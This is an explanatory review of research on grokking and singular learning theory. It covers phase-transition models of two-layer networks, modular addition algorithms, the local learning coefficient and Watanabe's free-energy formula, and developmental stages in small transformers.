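Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, calculated how a trained network's hidden units change at equilibrium. Their main example is a teacher-student model, not modular addition. The teacher depends on a single direction w\* (of length 1) in a d-dimensional input space:

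y = w\*·x + ε[(w\*·x)³ − 3 w\*·x]

The first term is linear, and the second is a cubic correction uncorrelated with it. The student has N hidden units with an S-shaped activation and outputs their weighted sum. It trains on n examples by gradient descent with weight decay and added noise until its weights follow the Gibbs posterior.

The order parameter is Φ = w·w\*, the overlap between one hidden unit's weights w and the teacher's direction. In a wide network, the hidden units become independent of one another, except that they all respond to the same remaining error. Let b be the part of the linear term that the network has not yet learned, and c the unlearned part of the cubic term. The probability of an overlap Φ is then proportional to exp(−d·s(Φ)), where

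s(Φ) = Φ²/(2σ_w²) − (2u/π) g (b − 2cg)²

g = Φ²/(1 + 2σ_w² + 2Φ²)

Here σ_w² sets how widely the hidden weights spread before any data arrive. The first term of s is the cost of a large overlap, and the second is the benefit of reducing the remaining error. Their relative size depends on the control parameter u, which Rubin and colleagues call the effective interaction:

u = n²σ_a²/(σ⁴dN)

The noise level is σ², and σ_a²/N is the variance of each output weight before training. More data or less noise increases u, while a wider network or a larger input dimension reduces it.

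At small u, s is lowest at Φ = 0. For ε = −0.3, two other valleys, near Φ = +1 and Φ = −1, become as deep as the one at Φ = 0 when u ≈ 30.2. These two valleys are equivalent, because reversing the signs of both a unit's input weights and its output weight leaves its contribution unchanged. Rubin and colleagues tested this on 200 trained networks at each size, starting with 700 hidden units, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples. With their settings, u reaches 30.2 when σ² is about 0.18, and the networks began to learn the cubic term at about that noise level. The transition became sharper as they scaled the networks up.

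The theory has three phases:

| Phase | Overlaps of the hidden units | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian feature learning | All spread around 0 | The network learns mainly the linear term |
| Mixed phase | Some around 0, others near +1 or −1 | It gradually learns the cubic term |
| Second mixture phase | Practically all near +1 or −1 | It continues to improve |

Some feature learning occurs even in the first phase, since the spread of the overlaps grows smoothly along the teacher's direction. In the last phase all the units have aligned with the teacher, much as in the specialized state of other two-layer networks.

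### The mixed phase

The hidden units do not all jump together once the outer valleys are the deepest, because the depth of those valleys depends on what the network has yet to learn. If every unit moved to Φ = ±1 at once, the network would learn much of the cubic term and c would shrink. This would reduce the benefit of a large overlap, so the outer valleys would become shallower than the one at zero and the units would tend to move back.

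In the consistent solution, only some of the units move, just enough to keep the valleys equally deep. When u increases a little, the outer valleys start to deepen and more units move into them, which reduces the remaining error and makes the valleys equally deep again. This continues over a range of u until nearly all the units have moved.

Rubin and colleagues compare this to water vapour that is slowly compressed, with the hidden units near ±1 corresponding to droplets. Droplets appear at a certain pressure. If all the vapour condensed at once, the pressure would collapse and the droplets would no longer be favoured, so only a fraction condenses, and the fraction grows as the volume shrinks. Each molecule is either in the vapour or in a droplet, but the total amount of liquid changes smoothly.

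A single unit's overlap therefore jumps, but each unit supplies only a small part of the network's output, so the output changes gradually. The held-out error has a kink at the threshold and then declines gradually, whereas in the binary perceptron the whole student jumps at once and its error drops to zero. A plot of the error alone would show an improvement beginning, while a histogram of the overlaps would show two separate new peaks. Rubin and colleagues suggest that outliers in such distributions could indicate that a network is close to grokking.

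They did a similar calculation for addition modulo P = 401, with 1,000 hidden units that square their inputs. The order parameters are now the strengths of the waves, or Fourier components, in a unit's input weights, and u has a different formula, 2σ_a²P²/(Nσ⁴). The mixed phase begins when the noise σ² falls to about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175. Over this range, the error falls by 30% while u, which is proportional to 1/σ⁴, rises by about 68%, so the output does not change abruptly.

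The depths of the valleys, by contrast, need to change very little. The exponent here contains 401 times the difference in depth so, ignoring the widths of the valleys, shifting that difference by 0.015 would reverse odds of 20 to 1.

### What the theory leaves out

The calculation describes equilibrium, with data, noise and width as the control parameters. It does not predict how long a network memorizes before it generalizes, which is the delay that made grokking famous.

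The theory also replaces sums over the training examples with averages over all possible inputs. This "equivalent kernel" approximation removes the gap between training and held-out error, so the theory cannot describe a network that fits its training data but fails on new examples. In the modular addition calculation, the training set contains every pair, so none are held out. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation "washes out" this aspect of grokking, and report that the same feature learning occurs with finite data sets, where there is a gap.

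For modular addition, the analysis also uses an unusual weight penalty to keep the equations simple. A more natural penalty gave qualitatively similar results in an approximate calculation. The theory suggests why new features could appear abruptly in individual neurons, but the step from memorizing to generalizing needs a separate explanation.

### Slow learning without a transition

One such explanation, from *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023), does not require a phase transition. The paper argues that a network groks when it first fits its data in the "lazy" regime and only later learns features in the "rich" regime. In the lazy regime, the network's output changes a lot while its internal features stay almost as they were at the start, so it behaves like a linear model built on random features. In the rich regime, the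 features adapt to the task.

They demonstrate this with a two-layer network that learns a quadratic function by plain gradient descent. If the input has D dimensions, a lazy network needs on the order of D² examples to generalize, while a network that learns features needs on the order of D. Between these amounts, the network can fit the training data early but still fail on new examples until its features align with the relevant direction. With far more data, training and held-out loss fall together.

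Multiplying the network's output by a larger constant makes training lazier and lengthens the delay before generalization. As the constant decreases, the delay shrinks continuously and eventually disappears. Reducing the constant also removes grokking from the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. *Position* (2025), which recommends simple linear models for studying training, accordingly treats grokking as a result of poor initialization. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses mathematically how the network first approaches the lazy solution quickly and then moves more slowly towards the rich one.

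Earlier theories attributed grokking to weight decay, which slowly shrinks the weights until the network reaches a simpler solution. Kumar and colleagues found grokking in networks that were trained without weight decay and whose weights grew. Weight decay may still matter in other cases, and *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal role of weight size as unresolved.

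### Grokking as the relaxation of a glass

A liquid that cools too fast to crystallize becomes a glass, whose molecules then rearrange very slowly towards a more stable state. In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025), Zhang, Shang and colleagues compare memorization to the fast cooling and late generalization to the slow rearrangement.

To test this, they estimated the entropy of a one-layer transformer at each combination of training loss and test accuracy. Ordinary sampling would rarely reach uncommon combinations, so they used a method that steers the network away from those it has already visited. They studied three tasks, training on half of all pairs modulo 67. The network groks two of the tasks and never learns the third.

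In the two tasks with grokking, Zhang and colleagues found no entropy barrier between memorizing and generalizing at low training loss. Typical weight settings with a low loss generalize well, so the memorizing network is neither at equilibrium nor in a metastable state. The test accuracy of typical settings also changes continuously as the training loss falls. Zhang and colleagues conclude that grokking is not a first-order transition and that Rubin and colleagues were wrong, but say that differences in architecture and data probably explain the disagreement.

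The evidence against the mixed phase is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The output also changes continuously in that phase, and the hidden units cross their barriers one at a time. A map of only training loss and test accuracy could therefore look smooth even if every unit had to cross a barrier. The map is better evidence against the idea that the whole network is trapped in a memorizing valley.

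Zhang and colleagues also built an optimizer that adds noise and moves toward high-entropy regions. On modular addition, networks trained with it generalized after about 2,000 steps, roughly as fast as with AdamW (a standard optimizer with weight decay), but test accuracy rose almost as soon as training accuracy did. The size of the weight vector grew to about 175, far above the fixed size of 30 that they could use to suppress grokking, which again counts against weight size as the sole cause. The optimizer is sensitive to its settings, and they have tested it only on arithmetic.

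### A finite-size test

A steep curve at one system size could come from either a phase transition or a smooth but rapid change, so physicists compare several sizes. In a phase transition, the change gets sharper as the system grows, and certain ratios of averages have the same value at the critical point for every size. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a two-layer transformer trained on modular addition.

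They used the prime p as the size and the fraction of pairs in the training set as the control parameter. Their order parameter measures how concentrated the internal activity is. To compute it, they recorded the network's activity on held-out pairs, found the independent directions in which it varies, and took the logarithm of the variance in the top five directions divided by the variance in the rest. The value is low when the activity is diffuse and high when a few patterns dominate.

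The first round covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and ten training fractions, with 50 runs for each combination. The curves became steeper as p increased, and the ratios for different primes crossed at a training fraction of about 0.39. A second round used six primes up to 397 and fractions from 0.36 to 0.46. The crossing point moved to about 0.42, and the spread of the crossings narrowed from 0.057 to 0.019.

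Bi and colleagues then tested whether the differences between runs keep growing with p, as they should at a transition, or level off. A power law fitted the peak variation better than a curve that levels off. The difference in the Akaike information criterion, a score for comparing fitted models, was 11.4 in the first round and 16.8 in the second. If the assumptions behind the score hold, a difference of 16.8 makes the worse model about 4,000 times less plausible. But they tried only one simple levelling-off curve, and the largest prime was less than ten times the smallest.

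The results do not establish whether the transition is continuous or first-order. At the two largest primes, one statistic turned negative, which hints at a first-order transition. But near such a transition, some runs should end in one phase and some in the other, producing two separate peaks in the distribution of results. The results of the 50 runs always formed a single peak.

The transformer's width stayed at 128 while the task grew, so its capacity could become the bottleneck at much larger primes. Every run also ended after at most 40,000 steps, so a network that would have generalized later counts as one that did not. The boundary may therefore partly reflect the time allowed for training.

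Bi and colleagues think their results fit a transition better than a general glassy slowdown. Some of the accounts are compatible, though, because they concern different variables. A network may need some minimum share of the data before the general rule is the favoured solution, which would produce a transition as the amount of data changes. It may also learn features so slowly that it takes a long time to find that solution, which would delay generalization.

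### Generalizing while the training loss is flat

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, set the question of transitions aside and asked whether a network can go from failing to succeeding on held-out pairs while its training loss stays level above zero. (This Kumar is not the one who proposed the lazy-to-rich account.)

Their loss is the cross-entropy, the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the network gives the right answer. A network classifies a pair correctly whenever the right answer has the highest probability, even if that probability is low. With p possible answers, a network that gets every training pair right can therefore have any cross-entropy between zero and ln p, the value for uniform guessing.

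The main experiment trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units on addition modulo 31. Each of the 20 runs started from new random weights and trained on a new random 80% of the pairs, leaving 193 for testing. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used earlier trial runs to choose the settings and the period to examine, updates 4,500 to 12,000, and fixed both before starting these 20.

During that period, training accuracy stayed at 100% on all 768 pairs in every run. The cross-entropy was about 1.5, so the right answer typically had a probability of about 22%, compared with 3% for uniform guessing. The cross-entropy varied by 6.3% to 7.8% within a run. Meanwhile, held-out accuracy rose from zero to between 91.7% and 98.4%.

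They measured the Fourier fraction, the share of the variation in hidden activity that depends only on the sum a + b. It rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. They also found that the hidden features could support correct answers well before the network gave them. Using only the training pairs, they fitted a new output layer to the hidden activity at various points in training. This layer reached 90% held-out accuracy by update 6,500 in every run, more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output layer did.

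The loss can stay level partly because of how the weights are updated. Each update moves the weights by a fixed distance however small the gradient is, so they keep moving on a plateau. Weight decay also limits the size of the output weights, which limits the network's confidence. Deeper networks still generalized when the special update for their hidden weights was replaced with an ordinary gradient of fixed length, but their loss kept falling as they generalized.

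The result depends on tuning. In separate tests of networks with one hidden layer, with ten runs per prime, 9 runs met a stricter criterion at p = 23, 4 did at p = 31, and none did at p = 47, 61 or 101. Networks with three to five hidden layers met it at p = 31 in 117 of 120 runs. In a one-block transformer whose output scale slowly decayed, the training loss rose while the network generalized.

### Two theorems about constructed networks

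Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also proved that this combination is possible for networks with one hidden layer. Both theorems cover a limited number of updates from specially constructed starting weights or from a small region around them. Neither theorem shows that training from random weights reaches such a region.

The first theorem holds for every prime p of at least 101. The training set consists of the pairs whose difference b − a is a nonzero square modulo p, which is just under half of all pairs. Throughout the period, the network gets every training pair right and its cross-entropy stays within 0.0201 of ln p, a variation of less than 0.45%. Held-out accuracy rises from 0% to 100%, and the Fourier fraction increases by more than 0.0998.

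The construction is less like learning than it appears from these numbers, because one group of hidden units computes the correct answer from the beginning, with a small margin. A second group is active only on held-out pairs, where it pushes the network towards wrong answers. A third has no influence on the output. Weight decay shrinks the second and third groups, so the first group comes to determine the network's answers on the held-out pairs, and the Fourier fraction rises because the unrelated activity fades. The network also has to be very large, with at least 515,302 hidden units for p = 101.

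The second theorem does not require the special training set or the high loss. Each pair enters the training set independently with probability 4/5, and the cross-entropy stays within 5% of a chosen level, which can be arbitrarily close to zero. The theorem holds with probability at least 1 − 2/√p over the choice of training set, for all primes p above some threshold, without an explicit value for that threshold. The network needs p²(p−1)² hidden units, and its starting weights are built from the training data.

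Held-out accuracy starts at zero and stays low until a chosen update J, when it reaches nearly 100%. A refitted output layer is accurate from the first update on. The Fourier fraction increases by at least 1/(24J(3p+1)) at every update. This bound guarantees only a very small total increase, and the fraction remains of order 1/p.

In this construction, accuracy jumps within a single update although the features change in small steps. An answer switches from wrong to right when the correct answer's score exceeds the highest wrong score, and gradual changes can bring many pairs to that point at once. This is another way a jump can occur without a first-order transition. In the experiments too, the Fourier fraction rose gradually over thousands of updates, with no sign of two competing phases.

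Only the training loss is flat in these results, so anyone testing the network on held-out pairs would notice the change.

### The clock and the pizza

Networks that have fully learned modular addition can compute it by different methods that held-out accuracy does not distinguish. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found two such methods in networks trained on addition modulo 59.

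Both begin by placing each number a on a circle, at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p for some whole number k. In the "clock" algorithm, the network adds the two angles, as one would with the hours on a clock. This requires multiplying the coordinates of the two points, which the attention layer can do. The score of a possible answer c is

cos(w(a + b − c))

and it is highest when c = a + b.

In the "pizza" algorithm, the network takes the midpoint of the two points. By a standard identity, this is

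cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network only has to identify the line, like finding the slice of a pizza on which a topping lies. The factor in front may be negative, which puts the midpoint on the opposite side of the centre. Doubling the angle removes this ambiguity, and the network can approximate the doubling with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. ReLU units compute absolute values easily. The score becomes

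|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is a weakness because it makes all scores small when a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, where their midpoint is close to the centre. With k = 1 and numbers that are 29 apart, the factor is only 0.027. On a circle with k = 2, the same numbers are almost next to each other and the factor is 0.999. Networks avoid this problem by combining several circles. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, it was 91.4%.

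"The Clock and the Pizza" tests what determines the algorithm by training separate networks with learned and constant attention weights mixed in different proportions. Networks with mostly constant attention used the pizza algorithm, and those with mostly learned attention used the clock algorithm. The boundary was fairly sharp, and in wider networks it moved towards a higher proportion of learned attention. All the networks compared had perfect validation accuracy, so accuracy did not show the change in algorithm.

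However, only the chosen answers were flat in the strictest sense, because the full outputs differed. A pizza network's score for the right answer depends on the difference between a and b, unlike a clock network's. Two such networks can give the same answer to all 3,481 pairs with different degrees of confidence, so their cross-entropy can differ.

Zhong and colleagues also did not observe a network switching from one method to the other, because they used a separate training run for each setting. Some networks seemed to combine the two methods, using some circles for the clock and others for the pizza. Many used neither in a clean form. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles.

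Later studies question how different the two methods are. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues established the angle doubling by checking the layer's outputs for all inputs, but did not explain how the layer does it. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), clock and pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after several divisions. Each group of neurons supports a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and only the right answer gets strong support from all the groups.

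*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes a geometric version of this idea. Two angles mark a point on a torus, the surface of a ring, and their sum marks a point on a circle. Clock and pizza networks would then compute the same map from torus to circle through different intermediate steps. If this hypothesis is right, a network that crosses the boundary between them changes those steps but keeps the same strategy.

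## A small autoencoder that trades simplicity for accuracy

Clock and pizza networks solve the same task about equally well. When one solution fits slightly better but takes up much less of weight space, which one dominates the Gibbs posterior depends on the amount of data. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory predicts how much data it takes for the dominant solution to change. Models such as neural networks are called singular because many weight settings produce the same function.

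The theory takes the limit in which the number of examples, n, grows while the network stays the same size. In the calculations for perceptrons and other teacher-student models, the number of weights grows along with the number of examples. Chen and colleagues tested the theory's predictions on an autoencoder small enough that they could work out its solutions by hand.

### Five features or six

The autoencoder receives six numbers, compresses them to two and tries to reconstruct the original six:

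f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W has two rows and six columns, and b holds six biases, so the model has 18 adjustable numbers. In every input, exactly one of the six features is active, with a random value between 0 and 1. The loss L is the average squared error of the reconstruction.

Each column of W is an arrow in a plane that represents one feature. When a feature is active, every output receives an amount proportional to the dot product of its own arrow with the active one, plus its bias. ReLU turns negative results into zero, so two features do not interfere if their arrows are at least 90° apart. At most four arrows can all be this far apart. With five, at least two are within 72° of each other, and the network needs negative biases to cancel part of the interference.

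Chen and colleagues showed that regular polygons are critical points of the loss, where its slope is zero. In the pentagon, the network represents five of the six features and always outputs zero for the sixth. Its loss is 0.0687, mostly from the missing feature. In the hexagon, the network represents all six features with more interference, and the loss is 0.0482.

The pentagon constrains three fewer numbers than the hexagon. Its sixth output is zero anyway, so that output's bias can take any sufficiently negative value, and the two coordinates of its arrow can take any values as long as the arrow is short.

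### Measuring complexity by volume

The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures this freedom. Take a solution at a minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is less than ε above it. As ε shrinks, so does the volume, according to

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

apart from a possible factor that depends on the logarithm of ε. A small λ means that plenty of nearly equally good settings remain even when the tolerance is tiny.

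*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two losses that each depend on two weights. For w₁² + w₂², λ is 1, and dividing the tolerance ε by 16 also divides the area by 16. For w₁²w₂⁴, λ is ¼, and the same change only halves the area. λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the tolerance is halved.

If the loss rises quadratically in d directions and stays flat in all others, λ = d/2. Rotating all the arrows of the hexagon together doesn't change the loss, which leaves 17 directions in which it rises, so λ = 8.5. The pentagon has three more flat directions, so its λ is 7.

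"Simple" here refers to volume, not to how short a description of the function would be. The main complaint in the blog post *my criticism of singular learning theory* is that a function that looks complicated could therefore have the lower λ, so the theory alone does not explain why neural networks generalize well. In the comments, a defender of the theory largely accepted this, and both sides expected the theory to be more useful for understanding phase transitions.

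### Watanabe's formula and the critical sample size

The total posterior weight of a solution and its surroundings is the integral of exp(−nL) over that region. Settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing. The remaining ones occupy a volume proportional to n^(−λ), so the integral is roughly exp(−nL) × n^(−λ). Its negative logarithm is the free energy, here for the whole network at temperature 1:

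F ≈ nL + λ log n

This is the leading part of Watanabe's formula, which he proved for singular models under some technical conditions. The logarithm is natural. L is in nats, so a loss one nat lower makes an example about 2.7 times as probable. As in the physics of the perceptron, the first term measures fit and the second measures volume.

Now compare a simple solution A with a more accurate but more complex solution B. Let ΔL = L_A − L_B and Δλ = λ_B − λ_A, both positive. The two free energies are equal when nΔL = Δλ log n, which gives the critical sample size n\*:

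n\*/log n\* = Δλ/ΔL

Most of the posterior probability is near A below n\* and near B above it, because n grows faster than log n. Since the two branches of the free energy cross at n\*, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) describes the change as a first-order transition. If B were both more accurate and simpler, it would have the lower free energy at every n, to leading order.

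For the pentagon and the hexagon, Δλ/ΔL is 1.5/0.02055, or about 73, and n\* is about 445.

### How visible is the switch?

One can also solve for the difference in loss between the two solutions:

ΔL = Δλ log n\*/n\*

Suppose Δλ = 100 and the switch happens at one billion examples. The natural logarithm of a billion is 20.7, so ΔL is 2,070 divided by a billion, or about two millionths of a nat per example. If the loss were 2 nats, the change would be about one part in a million, far too small to notice on an ordinary loss curve.

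| Critical sample size n\* | ΔL if Δλ = 100 | ΔL if Δλ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.012 | 1.2 |
| 10 million | 0.00016 | 0.016 |
| 1 billion | 0.0000021 | 0.00021 |
| 100 billion | 0.000000025 | 0.0000025 |

Two solutions can still compete at a billion examples only if they are almost equally accurate, because a large difference in loss would already have ruled out the worse one with less data.

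The posterior nevertheless switches sharply. Over the whole data set, the tiny advantage adds up to about 2,070 nats, just enough to offset the difference in volume. Adding three million examples, or 0.3% more data, moves the odds from 20 to 1 against the complex solution to 20 to 1 in its favour.

The held-out loss drops by slightly less than ΔL. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), a Bayesian learner's expected loss exceeds the best achievable loss by about λ/n, which is larger for the more complex solution. Subtracting Δλ/n\* reduces the drop in the example from 2.07 to 1.97 millionths of a nat.

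A small ΔL can still hide a large difference in behaviour. A ΔL of two millionths of a nat could come from a difference of 2 nats on one example in a million.

### The neglected terms

The full formula also contains a term of order log log n and a constant. The constant depends on the prior, the weighting of the settings before any data arrive, and on the shape of the region around the solution. Writing Δc for the difference in these remaining terms (B minus A), the condition for the switch becomes

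n\*ΔL = Δλ log n\* + Δc

Chen and colleagues used a prior that favours small weights and estimated Δc from the prior alone. The hexagon has longer arrows and larger biases than the pentagon, so the prior makes it about 16 times less probable (Δc ≈ 2.75). This raises the predicted critical sample size from 445 to 601.

When two solutions have exactly the same loss, the remaining terms alone can cause a switch. Suppose a new solution has a λ lower by 2 but a constant higher by 20. It takes over when 2 log n = 20, at about 22,000 examples. The lowest achievable loss does not change, and the expected held-out loss falls by only about 0.0001.

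Grokking might be a case of this kind. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) describe it as a move from a memorizing solution to a simpler one with equal loss. They point out that the trade-off between loss and λ cannot explain a transition that lowers complexity, but the lower-order terms might. Theorists understand those terms much less well than λ.

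### What the posterior did

To test the prediction, Chen and colleagues drew samples from the posterior by a Monte Carlo method, using ten data sets of each size. They sorted the samples by the number of corners of the polygon and the number of positive biases. The hexagon replaced the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples, close to the predicted 601.

The agreement holds only if the sampler, like the prediction, used the full squared error as the loss in nats. The probability model in their paper contains half the squared error. Using half the squared error, the same calculation would put the transition at about 1,300.

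The autoencoder has only 18 adjustable numbers, so the change is a gradual cross-over. By the paper's formula, the odds go from 20 to 1 against the hexagon at about 430 examples to 20 to 1 in its favour at about 765.

### What gradient descent did

In a second set of experiments, Chen and colleagues trained the autoencoder by SGD on 1,000 examples. They started some runs near a square to make transitions easier to observe, and 400 others from weights sampled from the posterior at n = 100. The loss plateaued at the values they had calculated for the known critical points. Each time the loss dropped from one plateau to the next, the estimated LLC rose.

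In one such transition, the network went from a square with one positive bias to a pentagon. The loss fell from 0.104 to 0.069, and λ rose by an estimated 2. The estimated free energies of the two solutions cross at about 380 examples, above which the pentagon has the higher posterior probability.

Chen and colleagues generalized from this to the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that whenever training takes a network from one solution to another, there is some sample size at which the order of their posterior probabilities also reverses. Evidence that training regularly led to solutions with both a lower loss and a lower λ would count against the hypothesis, unless the neglected terms could explain the reversal. In the autoencoder, every observed transition raised the estimated λ. For two of them, however, the predicted reversal occurs at such small n that Chen and colleagues considered the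 analysis inconclusive.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the same pattern would appear even if the posterior had nothing to do with training. Studies of deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation function, also find that gradient descent moves towards lower loss and higher complexity. They explain this by the path that gradient descent takes past a series of saddle points.

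The hypothesis also does not imply that the two kinds of transition happen at corresponding moments. SGD sometimes moved from the pentagon to a variant with a positive sixth bias, which always outputs the missing feature's average value. By the formula, the posterior odds between these two reverse at about 1,600 examples, but SGD made the move with a training set of 1,000. At that size, the odds favour the hexagon over the pentagon by about 1,700 to 1, yet no run moved from the pentagon to the hexagon.

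### Does gradient descent follow the posterior?

The failure to reach the hexagon illustrates the main objection to applying the theory to trained networks, which is that SGD need not follow the posterior. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) adds that the theory concerns the loss averaged over all possible data, whereas SGD moves on the loss of one particular sample. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends Watanabe's formula to reinforcement learning but still calls the link between the posterior's jumps and the stages of SGD training conjectural.

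In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) make the most direct attempt to close this gap. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material, where the LLC determines how much room there is at each place. They calculate that if SGD settles into a steady state in some region, its distribution there is the posterior modified to account for how easily SGD can reach each solution.

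They tested this by training many identical small networks to separate two classes of points. SGD ended up in one cluster of solutions more often than the posterior predicted. After the correction for accessibility, the two distributions almost matched. But the correction has an adjustable length scale, which they chose by checking how well the theory matched the SGD results, so the agreement is partly a result of fitting. The theory also assumes large batches and a steady state, and it does not cover adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which most developers of large models use.

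Defenders of singular learning theory mostly give a more practical reply. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) concedes that SGD need not find the most probable weights, but argues that the theory has been a useful guide to how internal structure develops. The LLC often changes when a network reorganizes, including in transformers. This supports using the LLC as an indicator during training, but not using n\* to predict when a switch will happen.

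The formula implies that the more accurate solution always replaces the simpler one eventually, but Carroll and colleagues found that when the training tasks were diverse enough, their small transformers kept the simpler solution until training ended. They could not tell whether the cause was too little training, too little capacity or a real difference between SGD and the posterior.

### Can one measure the LLC?

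Exact values of λ are known for very few networks. For the rest, Lau and colleagues estimate it by disturbing the trained weights and recording how much the loss rises:

estimated λ = (n/log n) × (average loss of nearby weights − loss of the trained weights)

The nearby weights come from Langevin dynamics on small batches of data, with an extra term that pulls them back towards the starting point. The user has to choose the step size, the number of steps and the strength of the pull.

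The estimates depend on these choices. With their standard settings, Chen and colleagues got negative estimates of λ for the solutions with the most freedom. A negative λ is impossible, because it would mean the volume grows as the tolerance shrinks. They report that the estimates still ranked the solutions correctly. Adjusting the step size to each solution removed the negative values, but nobody can do this in advance for a training run whose path is unknown.

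The sampling is not guaranteed to work in general. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) shows that the standard convergence theorems do not apply even to deep linear networks, because the slope of the loss grows too fast far from the minimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore compared five sampling methods on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights, whose λ is known exactly. A version of Langevin dynamics that adapts the step size to each weight was the most accurate. This is good evidence that estimates can work at scale, though only for networks without activation functions.

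Errors in the estimate of λ do not greatly affect the conclusion about whether the switch is visible in the loss. If the true Δλ is twice the estimate, a switch at a billion examples changes the loss by four millionths of a nat instead of two.

### Is there ever enough data?

Watanabe's formula becomes exact as n goes to infinity, but it may be inaccurate for finite n. Chen and colleagues warn against relying much on their results for fewer than 400 examples, where small changes in λ or in the constant can create or remove a predicted transition.

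The essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that the problem is worse in large networks, where the formula might need a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of weights. The formula also depends on directions in weight space being exactly flat, and slight deviations from flatness change the result. For instance, the loss w⁴ has λ = ¼, but adding even a small term such as 0.001w² changes λ to ½. With far fewer than a million examples, the posterior still behaves as if λ were ¼.

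The essay gives modular addition as an example where Watanabe's formula fails. There, a theory in which each neuron draws its weights independently from a common distribution predicts the free energy well, and no single solution with its surroundings dominates. According to the essay, experiments with LLC estimates are still valuable because they measure something meaningful even where the formula does not hold.

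The estimate of visibility survives in a more general form. The derivation needs only the volumes of weights within about 1/n of each solution's minimum loss, whether or not they follow a power law. Ignoring the prior, the two solutions are equally probable when

ΔL = log(V_A/V_B)/n\*

If the network stays the same size while n grows, the logarithm of the volume ratio grows only like log n, so late switches are nearly invisible. In the binary perceptron, the number of weights and the logarithm of the volume ratio both grow in proportion to the number of examples, so the loss difference does not shrink. For a large model, a switch at n\* is therefore hard to see only if the logarithm of the volume ratio is small compared with the number of training examples.

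## Language models during training and fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues could work out their autoencoder's solutions by hand. Nobody can do this for a transformer, but researchers can repeatedly estimate its LLC during training to measure how much room a solution has in weight space. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the LLC of two small transformers in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*. One had about 3 million weights and learned to predict the next token in ordinary text. The other had about 50,000 weights and learned linear regression. It received a series of pairs (x, y) that followed a random linear rule with some noise, and had to predict y for each new x. In-context learning, which is using earlier parts of the input to improve later predictions without changing any weights, helps with both tasks.

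### Stages in which the loss barely moves

Hoogland and colleagues placed a boundary between two stages wherever the estimated LLC levelled off. One run of the regression transformer had five stages:

| Training steps | Change in held-out loss | Change in LLC | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | The network learned the best prediction that ignores the earlier pairs |
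| 1,000 to 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | It learned to use the pairs |
| 40,000 to 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Many weights went to zero, and predictions for unusually large inputs got worse |
| 126,000 to 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The same changes continued and spread to earlier layers |
| 320,000 to 500,000 | −0.03 | +3.6 | No significant change found |

The fourth stage accounted for less than 2% of the total fall in held-out loss, but during it the LLC fell by about a quarter of the amount it had risen in the first two stages. Most of the weights that went to zero belong to the last normalization step, which rescales the network's internal activity before the output. The network's prediction came to depend on only a handful of dimensions. As a result, many other weights stopped mattering, which may be why the LLC fell.

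During the third and fourth stages, the predictions still improved slightly on typical inputs but got worse on inputs much larger than average. Such a change hardly affects an average over the training distribution, but a test on large inputs would reveal it. The change happened gradually, over 280,000 steps.

These two stages do not fit easily with the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis of Chen and colleagues. Because the loss and the LLC both fell, a corresponding transition in the posterior could come only from the lower-order terms of Watanabe's formula. Hoogland and colleagues say that fully explaining the stages in which the LLC falls is an open problem.

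The language transformer also went through five stages. It first learned which tokens tend to follow each other, then learned common longer phrases, and then built an induction circuit from attention heads in two layers. The first-layer heads record which token came before each position. The second-layer heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. The LLC fell during only one stage, between steps 6,500 and 8,500, when the first-layer heads were forming. It fell by 1.6, and the held-out loss also fell, by 0.18.

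Part of this circuit began to form in the second stage, before it had any measurable effect on the outputs or attention patterns. The heads that would later make up the circuit started to write to and read from the same part of the network's internal activity. The loss fell by 1.22 in that stage for other reasons, so nobody could have noticed this change from the loss curve.

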